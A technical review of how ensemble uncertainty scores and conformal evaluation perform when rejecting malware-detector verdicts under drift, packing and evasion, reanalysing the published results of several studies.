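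Suppose five members give a file an average malware probability of 5 percent. They disagree most if four output 0 and the fifth outputs 0.25. Even then, expected entropy (the aleatoric part) is 0.16 bits and mutual information (the epistemic part) is only 0.12. With five members and two classes, the aleatoric part is always larger when the average is below about 7 percent or above about 93 percent. A rule that compared the two parts would therefore label every verdict this confident as evasion, including confident mistakes on new families.

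Christensen and colleagues also trained image classifiers without three of the classes in each dataset, then tested whether uncertainty was higher on those classes. Expected entropy often detected the missing classes better than mutual information did, although mutual information is supposed to measure how unfamiliar an input is. In the largest networks, mutual information made up only about 20 percent of total uncertainty.

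Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, questions the usual claim that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty. In a malware version of Young's example, a company collects only type A files, which carry no information about type B files. All type B files share one label, which is equally likely to be malicious or benign. However many type A files the company labels, it still has one bit of uncertainty about type B, all of it mutual information. A single labelled type B file would remove that uncertainty. A team that detects drift therefore needs labels from the new family, not just more labels from its usual sources.

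Young also proves that disagreement between ensemble members can depend on how the developer trained them. For models that fit a fixed dataset exactly, the variance between members is proportional to the square of a setting that controls the size of the random starting weights, so doubling the setting quadruples the variance for the same data and file. If training leads all the members to the same predictor, disagreement falls to zero even though the real uncertainty remains.

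*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists further criticisms, including that mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance. A prior network with a flat distribution has a mutual information of 0.28 bits, while an ensemble split between 0.99 and 0.01 can exceed 0.7. Jain and Bates defend the measure because it has succeeded in detecting unfamiliar data and wrong predictions, but they agree that the two kinds of uncertainty are often hard to separate. Those successes support using mutual information to choose which files to examine, since that choice doesn't require knowing why a file is unusual.

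### When altered files stand in for unfamiliar ones

A prior network learns from examples how uncertain to be, so a developer could in principle teach it to respond differently to drift and evasion. Yumlembam and colleagues instead trained theirs to treat the two alike, by using altered files as the examples of unfamiliar data. They reasoned that such examples should resemble future threats, which change quickly and are hard to find. So they used an attack that looks for the smallest change to a file's features that makes a trained network misclassify it. The altered files lie near the decision boundary, but the researchers argue that they fall outside the distribution of the training data.

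They otherwise trained the network in the usual way, using a flat distribution as the target for the altered files and weighting familiar and altered files equally in the training loss.

If the training works as intended, the network gives a flat distribution to new families as well as to evasion samples, so both get the same high uncertainty scores. A rule could reject both, but it could not use the scores to tell them apart, because training had only one target for anything unusual.

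A developer could set two targets instead, such as parameters of 1 and 1 for unfamiliar files and 50 and 50 for altered ones. Predictive entropy would still be the same for both, but mutual information would be much higher for the unfamiliar files. This would require training examples of each kind, and the network might not recognise an attack unlike those it was trained on.

### Checking distance and consistency

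*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) looks beyond the final probabilities and measures how far an input's internal values in the network are from those of the nearest class, accounting for how the values vary together. This distance helped detect both unfamiliar and altered inputs. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) describes several other methods that use a single score to separate normal inputs from both kinds. Such a score can trigger rejection but doesn't distinguish a drifted file from an evasion sample.

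Yang and colleagues found the same limitation in CADE, a drift detector for malware. CADE compresses each file into a short list of numbers and measures its distance $d_i$ from the average training file of class $i$. It then calculates

$$\text{anomaly}_i = \frac{|d_i - \tilde d_i|}{b\,\tilde d_i}$$

where $\tilde d_i$ is the median distance for training files of that class and $b$ is a constant. A file counts as drifted if this score is high for both classes. In the tests, larger alterations generally fooled the malware classifier more often, but beyond a certain size they could also make CADE more likely to flag the file, because it no longer resembled ordinary benign software. CADE would then send the right file to an analyst but describe an attack as drift.

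Transcendent, a conformal method, could accept some of the files that CADE flagged. The version in these tests measured distance from the boundary between the classes, so a file far into the benign side looked like a typical benign file.

A consistency check tests whether a verdict survives small changes to the input. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, a 2026 paper on image classifiers, measured how often such a check ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one. The check did so 83 percent of the time for the weakest attack and 73 percent for the strongest. Ranking images by the network's highest class probability instead gave 37 percent and 2 percent. But when the attack also aimed to fool the check, the check's rate dropped to 9 percent at medium strength and 5 percent at full strength, because verdicts on the attacked images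 had become more stable than those on the clean ones.

### A three-way test on text

In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested whether a method could separate normal, unfamiliar and altered inputs to classifiers for film reviews and news articles. The unfamiliar texts came from other datasets, and the altered ones came from attacks that replaced words with synonyms until the verdict changed.

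They found that unfamiliar texts produced unusual values from the first layer of the network onwards. Altered texts looked normal in the early layers and became unusual only near the end, where the classifier also tended to be unsure about them. This led to a method with two steps:

1. Calculate how typical the text's second-layer values $h(x)$ are of the training texts, using

$$S(x) = \max_c \log \mathcal{N}\big(h(x);\mu_c,\Sigma\big)$$

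where $\mathcal{N}$ is a Gaussian density, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ describes how the values vary together. If the score is low, label the text unfamiliar.

2. Otherwise, look at the highest class probability. If it is low, label the text altered. If not, label it normal.

Chiang and Lee set each cut-off so that 5 percent of normal texts would fall below it, without using any unfamiliar or altered examples. The table shows the tests that had 500 texts of each kind, where random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

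| Classifier's training texts | Three-way accuracy |
|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 63–91% |
| Short film reviews | 62–81% |
| News articles | 53–82% |

A method that recognised all the normal and unfamiliar texts but mistook every altered one for normal would score 67 percent, and seven of the 30 results in these tests were lower. The highest accuracy Chiang and Lee report, 91.8 percent, came from a test with only 40 altered texts, where a method that ignored them could have scored 96 percent.

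The method may work less well on malware. The synonym attacks changed less than a quarter of the words and often left the classifier unsure. A malware author can make larger changes, which the first step might mistake for drift. If the changes instead look normal in the early layers and produce a confident benign verdict, as the stronger attack by Li and colleagues did, the second step would label the file normal.

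### The missing malware test

No published experiment appears to measure how well uncertainty separates familiar files, drifted files and evasion samples in malware detection. Li and colleagues came closest, testing the same detectors on familiar apps, apps from another source and altered apps. But they analyzed each group separately and did not measure whether any score could distinguish the last two. They also left out aleatoric uncertainty.

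A suitable test would run one detector on familiar files, later files from new families, and working evasion samples with small and large alterations. It would record predictive entropy, mutual information and a distance score for every file. The cut-offs would be set on earlier data that excludes some of the families and attacks. The test would also need an attacker who targets the scores, since the consistency check on images failed against such an attacker.

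The drifted group would have to include new benign software. All evasion samples are malicious, so a score could otherwise appear to identify drift when it only identified one class. The researchers should also report results separately for files that the detector labels benign, because that is the verdict an evasion attacker wants.

Finally, the test should use realistic proportions of drifted files and evasion samples. Suppose a detector rejects 950 drifted files and 50 evasion samples, and a method correctly identifies 80 percent of each. It would label 40 evasion samples and 190 drifted files as evasion, so only about 17 percent of its evasion warnings would be correct.

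## How do these scores compare with conformal methods?

Conformal evaluation judges a verdict by how typical the file looks compared with past files of the same class. Jordaney and colleagues brought the method to malware detection in 2017 with Transcend. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, analysed why it works and built a faster successor, Transcendent. Recent work such as *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) still cites both systems as the basis for rejecting malware verdicts under drift. An ensemble's uncertainty can be used instead of conformal evaluation or as an input to it.

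### From a strangeness score to a p-value

The method needs a *nonconformity measure*, a score that is higher for stranger files. It could be a file's distance from the average file of its class, or the probability the detector gives to the other class. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside some labelled past files as a reference set and train the detector on the rest.
2. Calculate the strangeness score of every reference file.
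3. When a new file arrives, let the detector label it, then calculate its score $\alpha$.
4. Find the *p-value*, the share of reference files in the predicted class that are at least as strange as the new file.
5. Reject the verdict if the p-value is below the threshold for that class.

If the predicted class has $n$ reference files with scores $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{\left|\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha\}\right|}{n}$$

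Suppose we measure the strangeness of a benign verdict by the detector's probability of malware. The reference set contains ten benign files, with scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.40. The detector gives a new file a score of 0.10 and labels it benign. Two of the ten reference files score at least that high, so the p-value is 0.2. With a p-value threshold of 0.15, the rule accepts the verdict. A file with a score of 0.30 would have a p-value of 0.1, and the rule would reject its benign verdict even though the detector rated the file 70 percent likely to be benign.

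Only the order of the scores matters. Squaring all of them, for example, would leave every p-value unchanged.

The p-value threshold of 0.15 accepts benign verdicts with a malware probability of up to 0.15 and rejects the rest. The two numbers match by coincidence. With a single fixed reference set, a p-value threshold always amounts to a cut-off on the underlying score, with a separate cut-off for each predicted class. The conformal step can therefore choose better cut-offs, but it can't rank the files within a predicted class any better than the score does.

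This also limits what we can learn from comparing a file with past ones. If strangeness means closeness to the boundary between malicious and benign, a file far on the benign side, like some of the altered malware in Yang and colleagues' tests, gets a high p-value even if it otherwise bears little resemblance to the benign reference files.

### What the guarantee requires

Conformal methods have a mathematical guarantee if the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the reference files and the new file is equally likely. With 99 reference files of the new file's class and no ties, the new file is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the files are ranked by strangeness. It has a 5 percent chance of being among the five strangest, so a threshold of 0.05 rejects about 5 percent of such files.

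The conformal guarantee covers only files compared with reference files from their own class. When a detector labels a malicious file benign, the method compares that file with benign reference files, and exchangeability doesn't determine how unusual it will look among them. So even under ideal conditions, a threshold of 0.05 doesn't limit accepted errors to 5 percent.

Drift breaks exchangeability because new malware families appear after the reference files, so the order isn't random. Evasion breaks it because the attacker designs the file to evade the detector. A new family may look unusual and get a low p-value, while a successful evasion sample may look more typical of benign software than most benign files do.

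A related method, *conformal prediction*, outputs a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one with at least a chosen probability. Conformal evaluation instead leaves the verdict to the detector and treats a low p-value as a sign that the assumption behind this guarantee has failed. Barbero and colleagues tested a rejection method based on conformal prediction, CP-Reject, and found that it could not separate drifted from ordinary Android apps. It did much better on PDF files, which had drifted less.

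Transcendent's p-values count every reference file equally. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proposes weighting the reference data so that, for instance, recent files count for more. In the example above, suppose the two strangest benign files were also the newest and counted three times as much as the others. The new file's p-value would rise from 2/10 to 6/14, or 0.43. Weighting reduces the damage that drift does to the guarantee, but for the first member of a new malware family there are no recent related files to weight.

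### Transcendent on later apps

The original Transcend retrained the detector once for every training file, leaving that file out each time. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. They developed cheaper versions:

- The *approximate* version leaves files out in ten batches and took 46 hours.
- The *inductive* version sets aside one reference set and took 11.5 hours.
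- The *cross-conformal* version trains ten detectors, each with a different tenth of the data as its reference set, and accepts a verdict if a majority of the ten accept it. It took about 36 hours, or as long as the inductive version if the detectors ran in parallel.

They also criticised the original experiments for simulating drift by joining two collections of apps. The training and test malware differed far more in the joined collections than in their own data, which would have made drift easier to detect.

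For their own test, they trained Drebin on AndroZoo apps from 2014 and ran it on apps from 2015 to 2018. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on accepted reference apps while rejecting less than 15 percent. The table shows F1 averaged over the 48 test months.

| Version | No rejection | Accepted apps, using p-values | Accepted apps, using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
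| Inductive | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Cross-conformal | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

The advantage of p-values is large, but in the inductive version it can't come from a better ranking. The strangeness score measured how close an app was to Drebin's decision boundary. The usual way of turning that distance into a probability keeps the apps in the same order, so suitable cut-offs on the probability should have rejected nearly the same apps. The two experiments also had different F1 scores before rejection, 0.44 and 0.41.

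The threshold search may explain part of the gap. It covered up to 100,000 random combinations of values between 0 and 1. P-values are spread fairly evenly over that range, but an overconfident detector's probabilities cluster near 1. If both class thresholds had to be above 0.999, a random pair would be suitable only once in a million tries on average.

The same question arises in their test on Windows programs from 2017. P-values also did better than probabilities in that test, especially in a month with a spike of unfamiliar malware, even though the strangeness score used to calculate the p-values was the probability itself.

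Barbero and colleagues also report that F1 on the rejected apps was 0 for the approximate and inductive versions, and conclude that the detector would have misclassified all of them. This doesn't follow, because F1 doesn't count benign apps that were labeled correctly. A score of 0 means only that the rejected apps included no correctly detected malware. The system rejected about 26 apps a day, nearly a fifth of all apps, while only about a tenth of all apps were malware. Even if it rejected all the malware, nearly half of the rejected apps were benign, and F1 doesn't show how many of those were labeled correctly.

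The cross-conformal version combines the decisions of ten detectors, so no single cut-off can reproduce it. In effect, it is an ensemble whose members differ in their training data instead of their random starting points. Requiring more of the ten to accept a verdict makes the rule stricter. When all ten had to accept, the system eventually rejected every app.

### Using an ensemble's uncertainty as the score

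Barbero and colleagues had already used an ensemble to supply the strangeness score for PDF malware. Their score was the share of trees in a random forest that disagreed with the forest's verdict. On files from a five-week period in 2012, almost all the verdicts the system rejected were wrong, and F1 on the accepted files reached 1. However, a forest's probability is often just the share of trees that vote for a class, so this score was probably close to an ordinary probability.

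Yumlembam and colleagues did the same with deep ensembles. They argued that a single model's probability can be overconfident on unfamiliar files, and replaced it with expected entropy, predictive entropy or mutual information from ten networks. They then compared four kinds of rejection rule:

- a threshold on the probability
- a threshold on one of the ensemble's uncertainty scores
- conformal evaluation based on the probability
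- conformal evaluation based on one of the uncertainty scores

The verdicts came from LightGBM averaged with the ten networks. Other versions of the detector averaged LightGBM with one ordinary network or with a prior network. The results below are for calibrated models, as in the calibration experiment on EMBER.

They trained the detectors on a random 60 percent of EMBER, set the cut-offs on another 10 percent and used the remaining 30 percent to test them on familiar files. They then ran the same detectors and cut-offs on two other collections. BODMAS contains 134,435 programs from August 2019 to September 2020, all newer than EMBER's. The UCSB collection consists mainly of packed programs, both malicious and benign. Most date from January 2017 to March 2018, the same period as much of EMBER, so this collection tests the detectors on unfamiliar packing more than on drift.

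### How the cut-offs led to different rejection rates

Yumlembam and colleagues objected to a fixed limit such as 15 percent because it could force a rule to reject too many files or too few. They instead chose the cut-off that gave the highest value of

$$H = \frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

on the validation files, where $A$ is the percentage of right verdicts accepted and $R$ is the percentage of wrong verdicts rejected. A cut-off that achieves 90 percent on both scores 90, while one that accepts 99 percent of right verdicts but rejects only 50 percent of wrong ones scores 66.

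This criterion is based on percentages rather than numbers of files. On the EMBER test files, the detector was right 308,504 times and wrong 1,496 times, so one percentage point is about 3,085 right verdicts or 15 wrong ones. When $A$ and $R$ are roughly equal, the criterion allows rejecting about 200 right verdicts to catch one more error.

The criterion also gives each score its own rejection rate. On familiar EMBER files, conformal evaluation based on probability rejected 11.8 percent of files, including 93 percent of the errors. With expected entropy, it rejected 18.5 percent of files but only 82 percent of the errors. Expected entropy, the ensemble's score, was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, so the criterion rejected more files overall. This difference in strictness affects any later comparison of accepted errors.

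### Packed programs

On the UCSB files, the detector's accuracy fell from 99.5 to 71.8 percent. It recognised 99 percent of the malware but wrongly flagged 84 percent of the benign programs, presumably because it had learned to treat signs of packing as signs of malware. (The paper lists high precision and low recall for this test, but its file counts imply the reverse.) The features were not the obstacle, since the detector was 98 percent accurate on UCSB files when the researchers trained it on other files from that collection instead.

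The table shows how each rule handled the verdicts of LightGBM and the ten networks. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Rejection rule | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 223,833 | 87,881 | 100% | 28.2% |
| Probability threshold | 165,329 | 45,702 | 67.7% | 21.7% |
| Mutual information threshold | 124,060 | 31,550 | 49.9% | 20.3% |
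| Predictive entropy threshold | 92,168 | 21,284 | 36.4% | 18.8% |
| Conformal, probability | 111,811 | 20,037 | 42.3% | 15.2% |
| Conformal, predictive entropy | 79,971 | 15,364 | 30.6% | 16.1% |
| Conformal, mutual information | 78,141 | 15,019 | 29.9% | 16.1% |
| Conformal, expected entropy | 76,826 | 14,157 | 29.2% | 15.6% |

Yumlembam and colleagues report in their abstract that conformal evaluation accepted 22.8 percent of wrong verdicts when based on probability and 16 percent when based on ensemble uncertainty, a reduction of about 30 percent. Those figures are correct, but the share of right verdicts accepted, which the abstract describes as "competitive", fell by a similar proportion, from 50 to 34 percent. Errors made up a slightly larger share of the accepted verdicts with ensemble uncertainty than with probability.

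The predictive entropy threshold cut accepted errors from 87,881 to 21,284, but it did so by rejecting 64 percent of all files, and 19 percent of the verdicts it accepted were still wrong. On benign programs, 83 percent of the accepted verdicts were wrong, barely below the 84 percent without rejection. A company that packs its software to protect it would have gained little from the rule, except that some false alarms would have gone to an analyst first.

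### The same comparison at equal rejection rates

Conformal evaluation based on probability accepted more correct verdicts and fewer incorrect ones than the predictive entropy threshold. The comparison with conformal evaluation based on ensemble uncertainty is less direct because the acceptance rates differ.

The expected entropy version did slightly worse than the probability version would have done with some of its accepted verdicts discarded at random. The probability version accepted 131,848 verdicts. Randomly cutting these to 90,983, the number the expected entropy version accepted, would leave about 77,200 right verdicts and 13,800 wrong ones on average. The expected entropy version accepted 76,826 right verdicts and 14,157 wrong ones. The predictive entropy version also did worse, accepting 15,364 wrong verdicts, compared with about 14,500 if the probability version's verdicts were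 randomly cut to the same number.

Unequal rejection rates therefore explain all of the reported improvement from 22.8 to 16 percent. Discarding the least confident verdicts instead of random ones would probably have improved the probability version's result further.

For missed malware, the ensemble's uncertainty did worse even without this adjustment. The expected entropy version accepted 142 benign verdicts on malicious files, even though it rejected far more files overall than the probability version, which accepted 39. Both numbers are small fractions of the 2,000 malicious files the detector missed, but these errors would let malware onto a network.

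### What the conformal step changed

The counts also show the conformal step acting as a pair of cut-offs. With predictive entropy as the score in both cases, this is how many verdicts of each kind the two rules accepted:

| Rule | Malicious verdicts accepted | Share wrong | Benign verdicts accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy threshold | 108,934 | 19.5% | 4,518 | 2.0% |
| Conformal, same entropy | 90,009 | 16.9% | 5,326 | 2.6% |

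When files were ranked by entropy, the conformal version kept the same order but set a stricter cut-off for malicious verdicts and a looser one for benign verdicts. The cut-offs moved in the same directions when probability was the score, and the number of accepted malicious verdicts fell from 203,286 to 122,962. In the version with a prior network, both rules accepted 8,971 benign verdicts, including the same 52 errors.

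Being stricter with malicious verdicts helped on the UCSB files because nearly all the errors there were false alarms. But the cut-offs came from EMBER, which contained no information about how the detector would fail on packed programs. If the shift had mainly caused missed malware, the same cut-offs might have made the result worse.

### One network, ten networks and prior networks

The ensemble also helped the probability-based rule less than its extra computation would suggest. On the UCSB files, conformal evaluation based on the probability from LightGBM and a single network accepted 111,253 right verdicts and 20,097 wrong ones. With ten networks, it accepted 111,811 right verdicts and 20,037 wrong ones, a reduction of only 60 errors.

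This suggests that the networks shared most of their mistakes about packed files, probably because all ten had learned from the same EMBER programs.

The detector with a prior network made more errors on the UCSB files, 91,345 in all, and missed 10,475 malicious files instead of 2,000. Its uncertainty scores were also poor guides to rejection:

| Rule for LightGBM with a prior network | Acceptance rate | Accepted verdicts that were wrong |
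|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| Predictive entropy threshold | 61.4% | 23.5% |
| Mutual information threshold | 63.5% | 23.7% |
| Conformal, probability | 63.9% | 18.9% |

The two uncertainty thresholds rejected more files than the probability threshold but still left a higher share of errors. This supports Yumlembam and colleagues' view that the prior network's uncertainty suffered because its training lacked suitable unfamiliar examples.

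Their broader advice to prefer ensembles over single models is harder to support. The conformal rule in the last row accepted 161,698 correct verdicts, and 18.9 percent of all the verdicts it accepted were wrong. The ensemble's predictive entropy threshold had almost the same share of errors but accepted only 92,168 correct verdicts. However, the conformal rule used the prior network's ordinary probability, so its result doesn't show that the network's uncertainty estimates were useful.

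### Newer programs

The detector with ten networks was 99.1 percent accurate on the BODMAS programs, although they were up to three and a half years newer than its training files. Yumlembam and colleagues conclude that there was no dataset shift, but the accuracy shows only that whatever had changed did little harm to the verdicts. The distribution of scores did change. At the same threshold, conformal evaluation based on probability rejected 11.8 percent of familiar EMBER files but 25 percent of BODMAS files. The two rates should have been about equal if the BODMAS files had been exchangeable with the EMBER ones. Conformal evaluation rejected 58 percent of the UCSB files.

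| Rejection rule on BODMAS | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133,159 | 1,276 | 100% |
| Probability threshold | 107,259 | 52 | 79.8% |
| Predictive entropy threshold | 87,578 | 47 | 65.2% |
| Conformal, probability | 100,804 | 20 | 75.0% |
| Conformal, expected entropy | 87,975 | 35 | 65.5% |

Here conformal evaluation based on probability kept nearly 13,000 more correct verdicts than the version based on expected entropy, and accepted 15 fewer wrong ones. Unequal rejection rates can't explain this, because the entropy version rejected more files and still accepted more wrong verdicts. Chance may account for part of the difference of 15 errors, but the difference in correct verdicts is too large for that.

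According to the paper, the two tests give opposite results, with probability preferable on familiar or mildly changed files and ensemble uncertainty preferable under severe shift. At equal acceptance rates, however, probability does better on both tests, clearly on BODMAS and narrowly on UCSB.

On familiar EMBER files, the conformal step did not help. With ten networks, the plain probability threshold accepted 281,026 correct verdicts and 96 wrong ones, while conformal evaluation based on the same probability accepted 273,289 correct and 106 wrong. The step helped more on the two unfamiliar collections, where it changed which class's verdicts faced the stricter test.

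### Random splits and other limits

Yumlembam and colleagues acknowledge that researchers generally recommend splitting malware data by date, but say that some of their files lacked precise dates. EMBER's training, validation and test files therefore all came from the same two years, so cut-offs set on the validation files may be too lenient for later files.

The tests on BODMAS and UCSB avoid that problem for the test files, but not for the cut-offs. BODMAS is also the only newer collection tested, and UCSB the only packed one. The paper doesn't report how the results vary between training runs, and training another ten networks might change a gap as narrow as the one between 15.2 and 15.6 percent.

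The researchers did not test malware altered to attack the detector, and they say such attacks could defeat their method even when it uses uncertainty estimates. If a strong attack drove the ensemble's entropy close to zero, the file would look like one of the least strange benign files in the reference set, and its p-value would be near 1.

### Has anyone compared the two under equal conditions?

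A fair comparison would have each rule reject the same number of files in each month, using only data from before that month, and then count the remaining errors. A test of this kind that includes both deep ensembles and conformal evaluation on malware still seems to be missing. Several come close:

| Test | Files in order of date | Equal rejection | Deep ensemble | Conformal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
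| Yumlembam and colleagues | BODMAS only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Barbero and colleagues | Yes | Only as a limit on past data | No | Yes |
| *DRMD* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Herzog and colleagues | Yes | Yes, 400 a month for counting errors | No | In four of 16 combinations, but not Transcendent |

Herzog and colleagues compare these scores with conformal methods under the fairest conditions. Four of their sixteen combinations of detector and score used a conformal method, but one reviewer objected that they had left out Transcendent, although they used its dataset.

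Barbero and colleagues ran one ensemble, DroidEvolver, alongside their own system. DroidEvolver combines five linear models and compares each model's score with those of recent apps of the same class, much as a p-value does. It ignores the votes of models that this check flags as unreliable, then retrains on its own verdicts. In every test period, the check rejected more correct verdicts than it kept. Barbero and colleagues suspect that DroidEvolver's small store of recent apps did not represent the full range of apps, which would make it a poor reference set. The failure is therefore weak evidence about deep ensembles.

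For the tests on familiar files, Yumlembam and colleagues plotted the shares of right verdicts accepted and wrong verdicts rejected across a range of cut-offs. For the detectors trained on EMBER and tested on UCSB, they plotted a single point for each rule. They could plot full curves for that test without training anything new, which would allow a direct comparison at any rejection rate.
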